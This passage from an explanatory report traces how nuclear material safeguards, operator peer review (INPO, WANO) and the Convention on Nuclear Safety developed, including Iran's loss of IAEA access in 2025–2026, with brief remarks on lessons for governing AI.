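| Voluntary offer (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state had withdrawn it as its agreement allows |

Only the first group, 75 states that all had the Additional Protocol, received the agency's "broader conclusion" that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities and that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For 61 of the other states, the agency had the protocol's tools but had not finished its evaluation. For the remaining 31, it lacked those tools. The states without the conclusion are therefore not under suspicion as a group.

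The 15 states without any safeguards conclusion have little or no nuclear material. They still use a 1974 text that suspends most inspections and does not require an initial report on their material. The IAEA Board recognised this as a weakness in 2005, but it cannot change the agreements without the states' consent.

States that accept the protocol can qualify for "integrated safeguards", which allow the IAEA to cut back routine checks where it has found no sign of secret work. According to a table by Japan's atomic research agency, JAEA, 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion were under integrated safeguards.

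The scale in 2025 was similar. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,000 samples, more than 24,000 seal checks, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

War affected two of that year's conclusions. The agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because it could not reach some declared material. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, attributed this to conditions outside Ukraine's control and noted that the agency had found no sign of proliferation. For Iran, the agency could not draw a conclusion even about the declared material it had been unable to verify. Ukraine was cooperating and Iran largely was not, but a state's cooperation cannot substitute for inspectors' access to the material.

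### States that choose what to show

The NPT requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers voluntarily offer some civilian facilities, and the IAEA selects a few of them for inspection. JAEA counts ten selected facilities across the five countries in 2024. The United States and Britain first made such offers in 1967, largely to reassure industrial countries that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

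The offers were never meant to limit the five countries' arsenals, and they cannot. A government may withdraw material from safeguards if its agreement permits, and the agency then records the withdrawal in its conclusion without calling it a diversion. It makes some sense to spend little on checking whether a country with thousands of warheads has secretly acquired one more. But as a result, the most experienced inspectorate in the world has hardly any practice in verifying restraint by great powers. This is awkward for anyone who wants to borrow the model for AI, because the United States and China, which lead in AI, are both among the five.

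India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Their agreements cover particular facilities and materials, and the IAEA has no general right to look at the rest of their programmes.

### Iran, 2025–2026

The agency's difficulty in Iran has been access. Iran has had a comprehensive agreement since 1974. It applied the Additional Protocol from late 2003 to early 2006, and again from January 2016 to February 2021 as part of a nuclear deal with six powers. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the deal. According to the IAEA (2025), this left a permanent gap in its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges.

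On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its agreement. The finding concerned undeclared nuclear material and activities that Iran had failed for years to explain, at several sites where inspectors had detected uranium traces. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) describes Western suspicions that the traces came from a weapons programme that ended in 2003. Iran maintains that its programme is entirely peaceful.

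On the day of the finding, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

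The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Director General's report of 4 June, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on the first day of the bombing. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. At 60 per cent enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one such quantity within a month, as it reminded Iran in July 2025. By December 2026 it had not verified any of the stock for almost 18 months.

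Cooperation briefly revived. In September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, and inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran. They did not get into any of the bombed sites. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

The agency then had to rely largely on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that the images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. They could not show what the vehicles carried. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its work in the country until it could inspect Bushehr at the start of June.

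Iran says the attacks made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry denied any non-compliance and blamed the attacks for the loss of access. The complaint has some merit, because one of the countries that bombed the sites also helps write the Board's resolutions, and an exact account of where the uranium is could serve as a list of targets. The IAEA acknowledged in November 2025 that the attacks had created a situation requiring both sides to cooperate.

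But the safeguards agreement does not allow Iran to suspend it, and it requires Iran to report on the affected material without delay. The IAEA counts 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities as unaffected by the attacks of June 2025, yet in the months covered by its June 2026 report, it had access only to the ones at Bushehr. The attacks therefore do not explain why inspectors could not visit the other unaffected facilities. In its resolution of 10 June 2026, the IAEA Board repeated that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

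Later that month, an interim peace accord between the United States and Iran raised hopes that inspectors would return. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported Director General Rafael Grossi's view that complying with the accord required inspections. Two days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that none were planned. Grossi wanted to start by checking whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing. Inspectors did not enter any Iranian facility over the following three months.

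On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The IAEA Statute had required a report since the finding of June 2025, as the resolution's four sponsors pointed out in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They described the 15-month delay as patience. The delay left room for diplomacy, but it also meant that a duty written as automatic had depended on when a majority was ready to vote.

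According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Security Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto a response. After the Board's previous referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. Those sanctions lapsed under the nuclear deal and returned in 2025, but they have not reopened the sites.

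In November the agency still did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that diplomats believed the plant was in the tunnel network there. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on 19 November. Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, a power station that runs on low-enriched fuel.

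## 1979–1989: Two reactor accidents lead operators to inspect one another

The IAEA's inspectors gained much more power over nuclear material after 1968, but they had no authority over the safety of a reactor that a state built and ran without asking for the agency's help. The biggest change in safety oversight came from the companies that ran the plants. American utilities began sending engineers to inspect each other's plants after an accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, and operators in other countries did the same after Chernobyl in 1986.

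### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a pump failure shut down the second reactor at the Three Mile Island plant. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. They concluded that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside.

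The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio. The staff there noticed in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that other operators might also cut off the water, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees quotes officials who remembered each utility of that period as an "island unto itself".

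President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. It called for strict government standards but also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979, two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's *Our History* presents the founding as a response to the commission. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), the utilities acted without federal direction and the commission endorsed their plan. The accounts can both be true, because the utilities were already planning the institute while the commission was at work.

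### Why one accident would cost them all

A utility with a perfect record could still lose its investment because of a badly run plant a thousand miles away. Rees took the title of his book from this predicament. James Ellis, who used to run INPO, counts 237 reactors ordered in the United States between 1965 and 1978, and 97 cancelled, in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015). Rising costs and slower growth in demand explain many of the cancellations, but the accident made the public and the regulator much less forgiving of every remaining plant.

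Devanney, a blogger and scathing critic of nuclear regulators, argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realise they were insuring one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear liability law, all reactor owners must contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant responsible. This can only partly explain why they began inspecting one another, because in 1979 the law capped the contribution at $5 million per reactor, a small sum beside the cost of a plant. Fear of losing public permission to operate was probably a stronger motive.

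It also helped that most American utilities were regional monopolies at the time, so a company could teach another to run its reactor better without losing customers to it.

### Chernobyl and a worldwide association

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They ran the reactor at very low power, with safety systems switched off and nearly all the control rods withdrawn. In that state the reactor was unstable, because the chain reaction sped up as cooling water turned to steam. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite tips of the rods briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. The power surged, and explosions tore the building open. The reactor had no Western-style containment building, and radioactive fallout spread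 across much of Europe.

Soviet specialists had noticed the effect of the rods during tests in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. As in Pennsylvania, the warning had not reached the operators, who did not know how dangerous the effect was.

The Chernobyl accident also showed that operators could suffer for failures abroad. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors by 1990, although none of its reactors shared Chernobyl's design. Governments responded to the accident with treaties. The operators met in Paris in 1987 at the invitation of Walter Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity generator, and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. Soviet and American operators both joined, although the Cold War had not yet ended.

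WANO works through regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, and INPO runs the one in Atlanta. The association now has more than 120 members, which operate over 430 reactors.

### A review from start to finish

WANO began peer reviews as a voluntary pilot in 1991 and later required members to host them. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, took part in one in 2013 and described the process in Nuclear Engineering International the following year.

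The team has up to 25 members. Its leader must have reached roughly the rank of plant manager and have at least ten years' experience, and the others need at least five years. WANO tries to include someone from each of its four regions. The experts at one review of Zaporizhzhia before Russia's invasion came from Hungary, Russia, Armenia, Iran and Ukraine, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

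About six months ahead, the plant sends the team its procedures, test schedules, performance figures and analyses of past mishaps. The leader and a few others make a preliminary visit. The full team then spends at least ten long working days on site. Its members watch staff run and maintain the plant, interview them, check documents, and observe how control-room crews handle emergencies in a simulator. They pool their findings every day.

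They compare what they see with a document that Kovynev likens to a description of an ideal nuclear station, so a plant can satisfy every regulation and still get a long list of "areas for improvement". For each one, the team writes down the facts, the possible consequences and the likely causes. The managers check the facts, and the team presents the main problems to the company's chief executive in person.

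Only the host company and WANO's regional centres receive the report. The regional centre helps with the repairs and can send specialists from other plants. A smaller team, often with some of the original reviewers, usually returns after two years to see whether the changes worked. Kovynev stresses that reviewers are meant to be partners rather than inspectors, though he admits that nobody enjoys being reviewed.

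INPO's reviews are similar but depend more on permanent staff. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described its methods in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). A typical team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies for that review only. The review took five or six weeks, including two at the plant.

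INPO has since added continuous monitoring. INPO's analysts follow performance data from every plant and send its managers a summary twice a quarter, according to the chapter INPO wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO also now makes a smaller visit midway between full reviews, so it visits each plant about every two years.

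### What happens to a bad plant

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how, once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all the nuclear utilities, then 26 of them, in a private room and read out everyone's grades. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1. A grade of 5 meant a shutdown, but no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. About 40 per cent of plants had a 1, and nearly all the rest had a 2 or 3.

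The grades also affect insurance premiums. American nuclear utilities insure their plants against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for a plant with a good grade. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and might well lose its coverage. In 2011 the insurer could look at the grades in INPO's office but not take copies, whereas it now receives copies of the reports.

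If a company will not act, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and ultimately suspend the company's membership. INPO must also make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that the company has not reported.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO depended on the regulator. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. For more than two years INPO sent letters, held meetings and repeated its inspections, but it could not make the owner fix the plant. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan and helped to remove several top executives responsible for the plant.

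WANO has less leverage over its members. It had no comparable grades until after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) describes its rating as confidential feedback for a company's chief executive. No worldwide mutual insurer exists to raise a company's premium after a bad rating. The members' regulators range from strong to feeble, and WANO gives outsiders no information about its reviews. A chief executive who ignores a report may face awkward conversations with foreign colleagues but few other consequences.

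### Did it work?

American plants now run far better than they did in 1979. INPO's chapter in the NRC report puts the median capability factor, the share of its full output that a plant is available to produce, above 93 per cent. Around 1980 it was roughly 60 per cent. Emergency shutdowns and radiation doses to workers have fallen sharply. Rees credited much of the early improvement to INPO and to the shared sense of duty it created among managers.

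Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). This is useful evidence, though it concerns reliability, which is easier to measure than the risk of a meltdown.

INPO's share of the credit is hard to measure because every American company licensed to run a nuclear plant has always been a member, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. The NRC also changed at the same time. The agency's historian, in *Three Mile Island*, considers the accident the most important event in half a century of American nuclear power regulation. Operators also gained experience, and they had a commercial reason to improve because idle reactors are so expensive.

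Critics of the NRC disagree about how much it contributed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credits the NRC's interventions with restoring a healthy attitude to safety at several plants, but finds the agency's own attitude no better. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project On Government Oversight accused the NRC of dismissing more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring any change. If the Project On Government Oversight is right, INPO deserves more of the credit.

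The absence of another meltdown in the United States is weaker evidence that the risk fell than it seems. In 1985 an NRC commissioner cited an official estimate of about a 50 per cent chance of another severe accident within 20 years. If that estimate had been correct and the risk had stayed the same, the country would still have had about a one in four chance of going the 41 years to 2026 without one.

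### Secrecy, soft judgements and Fukushima

Neither body publishes its reports on individual plants, so people living near a plant cannot find out whether it is rated 1 or 4. Defenders argue, plausibly, that staff speak more freely to colleagues who will keep their mistakes private. INPO also tells its members to avoid using its documents in lawsuits. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

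Members may also overlook the same problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors had both missed the damage. INPO started special reviews of such leaks the next year.

WANO's worst failure was at Fukushima. In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company, a WANO member, calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike its Fukushima Daiichi plant, which it had built to withstand less than six. It did not strengthen the defences in time. On 11 March 2011 a wave about 15 metres high knocked out the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

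A WANO review was poorly suited to catching this because its teams mainly watched how people ran a plant. The height of a sea wall is a design question, and Kovynev wrote as late as 2014 that WANO did not advise on design. Other operators could also hardly force a company to spend heavily on a danger its government had not required it to address.

After the Fukushima accident, WANO began reviewing every plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. It added numerical ratings and began to review company headquarters, which made sense because executives in Tokyo had decided what to do about the tsunami estimate. It now also reviews new reactors before they start up. These reforms brought WANO closer to INPO, but they did not give it a regulator or an insurer to back up its advice.

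### Start-ups that have not joined

The oil spill commission thought INPO would be hard for the oil industry to copy. Nuclear utilities ran a small number of fixed sites with fairly similar technology, whereas oil companies competed fiercely, used varied methods and feared that inspectors from rival firms would learn their secrets. Oil companies also worried that cooperating on safety might break antitrust law, a concern that AI companies now share.

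By 2026 the nuclear industry was becoming more varied, as dozens of companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, developed new types of small reactor. In April, Camacho found that of the nine companies in a US Department of Energy pilot programme, only Natura Resources was in INPO's programme for suppliers, which is a looser tie than membership. Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit, because INPO had designed its methods for large plants and the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small ones. That is a reasonable position for a company with a single test reactor, though INPO was offering newcomers a part in adapting its rules.

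Their reactors started up before there was an answer. The American Nuclear Society's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC* (2026) reports that Aalo, Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics, all in the pilot programme, had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction by 4 July. Five new designs did so between June and early November, according to POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

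On 21 July, TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming, became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO. Others may follow once they need commercial insurance, since insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor.

The NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and considers INPO's assessments "way more intrusive" than the NRC's. This argument is somewhat persuasive for utilities that have been INPO members for decades, but it does not apply to a start-up that has never run a commercial reactor and has not joined INPO.

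## 1994–2026: A nuclear safety treaty without inspectors

After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the companies that ran reactors agreed to inspect one another. Governments adopted three treaties on preventing and handling nuclear accidents between 1986 and 1994, but none of them gives foreign officials a right to enter a plant and check whether it is safe.

### Fallout before the news

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and other governments found out from their own instruments two days later. On the morning of 28 April, workers set off the gate alarms at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, according to *Chernobyl its impact on Sweden* (1986), a report by the Swedish radiation protection institute, SSI. Jensen and Lindhe recount in *Monitoring the fallout* that Forsmark evacuated part of its site before measurements all along the coast showed that the radioactivity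 came from somewhere else.

Anneli Salo, who headed the IAEA's radiation protection section at the time, wrote in *Information exchange after Chernobyl* that the mix of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor rather than a bomb, probably one containing graphite, and that the weather pointed to the Soviet Union. Time magazine reported that Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened. At 9 p.m., about 68 hours after the explosion, a Moscow newsreader read out a four-sentence statement.

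The IAEA had no mandate to ask its members for radiation measurements or advise them on public health. Twenty-three countries sent it readings anyway, and from 9 May the Soviet Union supplied daily figures from seven monitoring stations. International guidance covered only people close to a damaged reactor, so governments hundreds of miles away had to decide what to do about lightly contaminated milk and vegetables. Small amounts of fallout reached China, Japan and the United States.

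Forty years later, Swedish authorities still advise hunters in the affected areas to test wild boar before eating it. The Kyiv Post gives an estimate of around 300 additional cancers in Sweden over many decades. That is a small increase for a whole country, but the Swedish government had no say in how the reactor was run.

Governments considered a treaty on emergency assistance in the 1960s but gave up, and in the early 1980s they settled for guidelines. After Chernobyl, they negotiated two treaties in four months, according to NEA (2006), a collection of legal studies from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA.

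The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (in the text published by Bulgaria's regulator, BNRA) requires a state that has an accident to tell other countries "forthwith" if the release may reach them in amounts that could matter for their safety. It must then supply details such as the likely cause, the make-up of the release and the weather forecast. The government that has had the accident is the first to judge whether the release meets this threshold, when it may know little and be badly embarrassed. If it decides that the release will stay within its borders, reporting is optional.

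The other treaty, the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), allows a state to ask for foreign experts and equipment, but no one can send them without its consent. The state normally directs their work on its territory.

### Large nuclear countries write the rules

Neither treaty did anything to prevent accidents. At a 1991 IAEA conference convened at the European Community's suggestion, Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed a treaty that would. About 100 experts from 45 countries then spent two years drafting it.

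The group's members divided largely according to how many reactors their countries had. Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, the group's secretary, recalls in the NEA volume that countries with few or no nuclear plants, most of them European, wanted detailed rules covering the whole civil nuclear industry. Some wanted the IAEA to carry out mandatory safety controls. Countries with large nuclear programmes preferred a short list of principles that would apply only to power plants, and they got it.

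Any system of outside checks seemed to conflict with the principle that each state was responsible for its own plants. The experts resolved this by accepting that a state's "enlightened self-interest" in avoiding accidents would work better than control from abroad, and that other states could add some pressure. This argument could be right even though it suited governments that did not want inspectors.

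China and many developing countries also wanted the treaty to provide for technical assistance with safety. The main OECD countries feared an obligation to pay for it, and worried that help might go to states that had made no binding commitment to forgo nuclear weapons. The final text mentions technical cooperation "where appropriate".

### What the convention requires

A diplomatic conference adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996. The preamble places responsibility for safety on the state with jurisdiction over a plant. The main provisions, from the Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), all leave a good deal to that state:

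| Articles | What a state must do | What it keeps in its own hands |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Review existing plants, make all reasonably practicable improvements, and plan to close plants it cannot upgrade | The closing date, which may depend on energy needs and economic effects |
| 7–9 | License and inspect plants, and keep the regulator's work separate from the promotion of nuclear power | The content of the safety rules |
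| 16–17 | Give neighbours information for emergency planning and consult them about new plants | The decision to build |
| 5, 20–21 | Report on its compliance and attend a review meeting at least every three years | The writing of the report |
| 25, 27 | Agree on a public summary of each meeting | A share in the consensus, and confidentiality for what delegates say |
| 29 | Consult the other parties about any disagreement | Everything else, since the treaty provides no court, arbitrator or penalty |

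The convention is weaker than the two treaties of 1986 on settling disputes. Those treaties allow a state to take a case to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, although a government can opt out of this provision when it joins.

The NEA volume describes Article 6 as plainly aimed at Soviet-designed reactors in central and eastern Europe. The American government asked the Senate to approve the treaty as a way to encourage the governments running those reactors to build up their regulators. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995) also explained that the convention sets no standards for plants and that the United States would need no new law to comply. The drafters called it an "incentive" convention because a treaty that requires so little is easier to join, and they hoped that countries would join first and improve later.

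### One report and its readers

In France's most recent review, governments had to submit their reports by 1 September 2025, send one another written questions by 15 December, and answer them by 16 March 2026, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) on the meeting that followed.

ASNR, the French regulator, describes its part in the review in *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Its staff studied many foreign reports and sent comments to more than 80 countries. France received over 240 questions in return, which the regulator and the French operators answered.

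For the meeting in Vienna, the parties split into seven groups, each including countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. On 17 April the regulator's deputy head presented the French report to France's group, and an executive from EDF, the company that runs France's reactors, gave the operator's view. Other delegations asked about upgrades to older reactors, a recent reform of French safety oversight, and the supply of skilled staff.

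The group credited France with nine "areas of good performance" and one "good practice", an industry plan for training enough workers. It also named two issues to watch. The regulator will have to assess several applications for new reactors at once, and it must take a position on running existing reactors for more than 60 years.

Those points are sensible, but the regulator had probably already identified them. Nobody in the group visited a French reactor or checked the report against conditions at a plant, and the members agree on each country's review by consensus. Preparing the report may do more good than the meeting. IAEA legal staff, writing in the NEA volume, point out that a government has to examine its whole system to describe it, and that foreign specialists then read the description closely.

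### Fukushima and the random reviews

The convention's fifth review meeting opened on 4 April 2011, while workers at Fukushima Daiichi were still struggling to cool three melted reactors. According to the NTI, an American non-profit that tracks nuclear treaties, the delegates found a high degree of compliance with the convention. Japan had been a party from the start, but its safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, despite the separation that Article 8 requires. Japan did not set up an independent regulator until 2012. Other governments had several chances to object during peer review, but they could not force Japan to change.

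In June 2011 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, came closer to proposing a safety inspectorate than any other head of the agency has. He suggested in a speech to a ministerial conference that IAEA experts review one in ten nuclear plants, randomly chosen, over three years. All member states would see the reports, and the experts would return to check that the operators had acted on them.

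Any single plant would have had a fairly small chance of a visit. If the agency drew a fresh tenth of the world's plants every three years, the chance of at least one review in a decade would be:

1 − 0.9^(10/3) ≈ 0.30, or 30 per cent

Amano expected operators to be more careful if their plants might be selected for review. To avoid spending years negotiating a new treaty, he asked states to consent in advance to reviews of all their plants. This was quick, but a government could escape the system by withholding consent. He told the ministers that states would remain responsible for safety.

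The agency's report on the conference, IAEA (2011), describes broad support for his proposals, but CHEManager's *UN Atom Chief Yukiya Amano Urges Nuclear Safety Inspections, Tests* correctly predicted resistance from countries worried about outside involvement. Governments with large or growing nuclear industries, including the United States, China and India, wanted national authorities to keep control of decisions about reviews. Germany, Switzerland and some others wanted firmer commitments. The split did not simply follow the size of a country's industry, since Russia had called that spring for the IAEA's safety standards to become mandatory.

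In September 2011, the IAEA's members unanimously endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety that dropped the random selection. The plan asked each country with nuclear plants to voluntarily invite an IAEA team to at least one of them within three years. The agency had offered such visits since 1982. IAEA (2011) quotes Amano's hope that greater transparency would give governments more reason to carry out the plan and be seen to do so.

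He had more success in expanding the IAEA's role in providing information. During the Fukushima accident the agency had largely been limited to passing on what Japan had confirmed, and the plan authorised it to publish its own analysis and forecasts in a future emergency. Allowing the agency to comment on an accident required little of governments, but they would not let it choose which of their plants to examine beforehand.

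### Switzerland tries to amend the treaty

Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the convention's article on design and construction. It would have required states to design plants so that an accident would not contaminate the surrounding land for years, and to apply that objective to existing plants when deciding what to improve.

The part about existing plants was the most disputed, because thicker walls and better filters are much cheaper to include in a new reactor than to add to an old one. The United States, which had about 100 reactors, most of them decades old, led the opposition. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave different countries under different rules. Supporters of the amendment suspected that the cost of refitting American plants mattered more.

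The official argument had some force. Under Article 32, an amendment takes effect only when three quarters of the parties have ratified it, and then only for those that have. At the time, the 2005 amendment on protecting nuclear material from theft was still waiting for enough ratifications. But a long wait is a reason to begin early, and it does not explain why a country would decline to ratify the new rule itself.

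On 9 February 2015 the parties set the amendment aside and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. It applies the Swiss objective to the design of new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular assessments and reasonably practicable improvements. This added little to Articles 6 and 14 of the convention, which already required much the same, even though the Swiss had wanted the most change at existing plants.

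### The April 2026 meeting

The Convention on Nuclear Safety had 98 parties by April 2026, including Euratom, the European Union's nuclear community. According to the IAEA summary, 87 of them attended the tenth review meeting in Vienna. Thirteen parties submitted no report, and 11 others, including China, submitted theirs late. A third of the parties asked no written questions.

None of the 13 parties that failed to report has a nuclear power plant, so their absence leaves few reactors unexamined. On paper, the parties that took part were thorough. They exchanged 5,481 written questions, and only 79 went unanswered. The groups then identified 22 good practices, 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions. They gave praise more often than criticism, which is perhaps natural among officials who will have to work together again in three years.

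The parties also reaffirmed the Vienna Declaration and judged their own national reports to be in line with it. The public summary does not identify plants that fall short or show which country has the most dangerous reactor.

A more serious gap is Iran, which runs the Bushehr power reactor but is not a party to the convention. According to the NTI, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates pressed Iran to join in 2013 because the plant stands in an earthquake zone and is nearer to five Arab capitals than to Tehran. In 2026 IAEA inspectors could still enter Bushehr to verify its nuclear fuel, but the convention did not oblige Iran to tell its neighbours whether the reactor could withstand an earthquake.

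The parties may soon have to decide what the convention covers. It applies to "land-based" civil power plants, and companies are now developing much smaller and more varied reactors. France, Japan and Canada proposed using the review cycle that ends in April 2029 to discuss which types the convention should cover.

### Exceptions in Europe

The European Union has gone further than any other group of states. In 2009 it adopted a directive that turned the convention's obligations into EU law. After Fukushima it added a safety objective similar to Switzerland's and a joint review of one technical subject at least every six years. Even countries without reactors have duties. Maltese law requires the country's regulator to assess the national system at least once every ten years and invite foreign reviewers. If a government ignores the directives, the European Commission can take it to the EU's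 Court of Justice.

National regulators still license and inspect the plants. The Commission employs inspectors who check the accounts of nuclear material across the EU, but none who decide whether a reactor is safe to run. The division between international safeguards and national safety regulation therefore holds even in the EU, whose members have given up national control over many other things.

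The EU had more influence over countries that wanted to join. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agreed to close eight Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of membership. Article 6 had been written for reactors like these, but the convention offered governments nothing in return for closing them.

At the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, national control has broken down. Russian forces seized the plant in March 2022, and Russia claims jurisdiction over it. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) objected to Russia's attempt to report on the plant under the convention and said the occupation kept Ukraine's regulator from doing its job. Ukraine told the meeting that it could only partly fulfil its obligations.

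In 1994, the treaty's drafters deliberately based responsibility on jurisdiction instead of location. They did not provide for a plant that the legally responsible state cannot enter and that another state controls without a recognised right to be there. According to ASNR, much of the debate over the 2026 summary concerned Ukraine, on which states held opposing positions, but the parties reached consensus on a text. A footnote in the IAEA summary records that some parties disagreed about the reporting on the plant, and their statements are in a separate report by the meeting's president.

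IAEA experts have been stationed at Zaporizhzhia in rotation since September 2022, the agency's most sustained safety presence at any reactor. They observe the state of the plant, publish what they find and help arrange repairs. But they can work there only if Ukraine agrees and Russian forces let them through, and no treaty would require another occupying army to admit them.

### Why safety stayed national

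Four things could explain why states accepted inspectors for nuclear material but refused them for safety. Each explanation has some support in this history, and its strength matters to anyone hoping to copy the arrangement for AI.

The treaty's drafters relied on self-interest to explain why it needed no inspectors. A government wants to avoid an accident at its own reactors, but it may want to divert plutonium and conceal it, so only diversion calls for foreign inspectors. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but wanting to avoid an accident does not guarantee paying to prevent one. Soviet specialists knew about the dangerous control rods before Chernobyl, and the owner of Fukushima Daiichi had calculated the height of the tsunami beforehand. A government also has a motive to hide an accident once it has happened, as Moscow showed in 1986.

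Another explanation is that most of the harm from an accident falls near the plant. The NEA volume notes that binding international rules came much earlier for ships and aircraft, which travel, than for reactors, which stay in one country. But radiation also crosses borders, and de Wright (2012) argues in *The “Incentive” Concept as Developed in the Nuclear Safety Conventions* that Chernobyl forced even distant countries without nuclear power to recognise the risk. Most of the heavily contaminated land was in the Soviet Union, but since the Soviet breakup most of that land has been in Belarus and Russia rather than Ukraine, where the plant is.

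Self-interest also gives a government too little reason to prevent harm that crosses its border. Suppose 60 per cent of the damage from an accident would fall abroad. A government that counted only its own losses would pay for a safety measure only if it cost less than 40 per cent of the damage it was expected to prevent. It would reject measures that cost more than that, even if they were worthwhile for the region as a whole.

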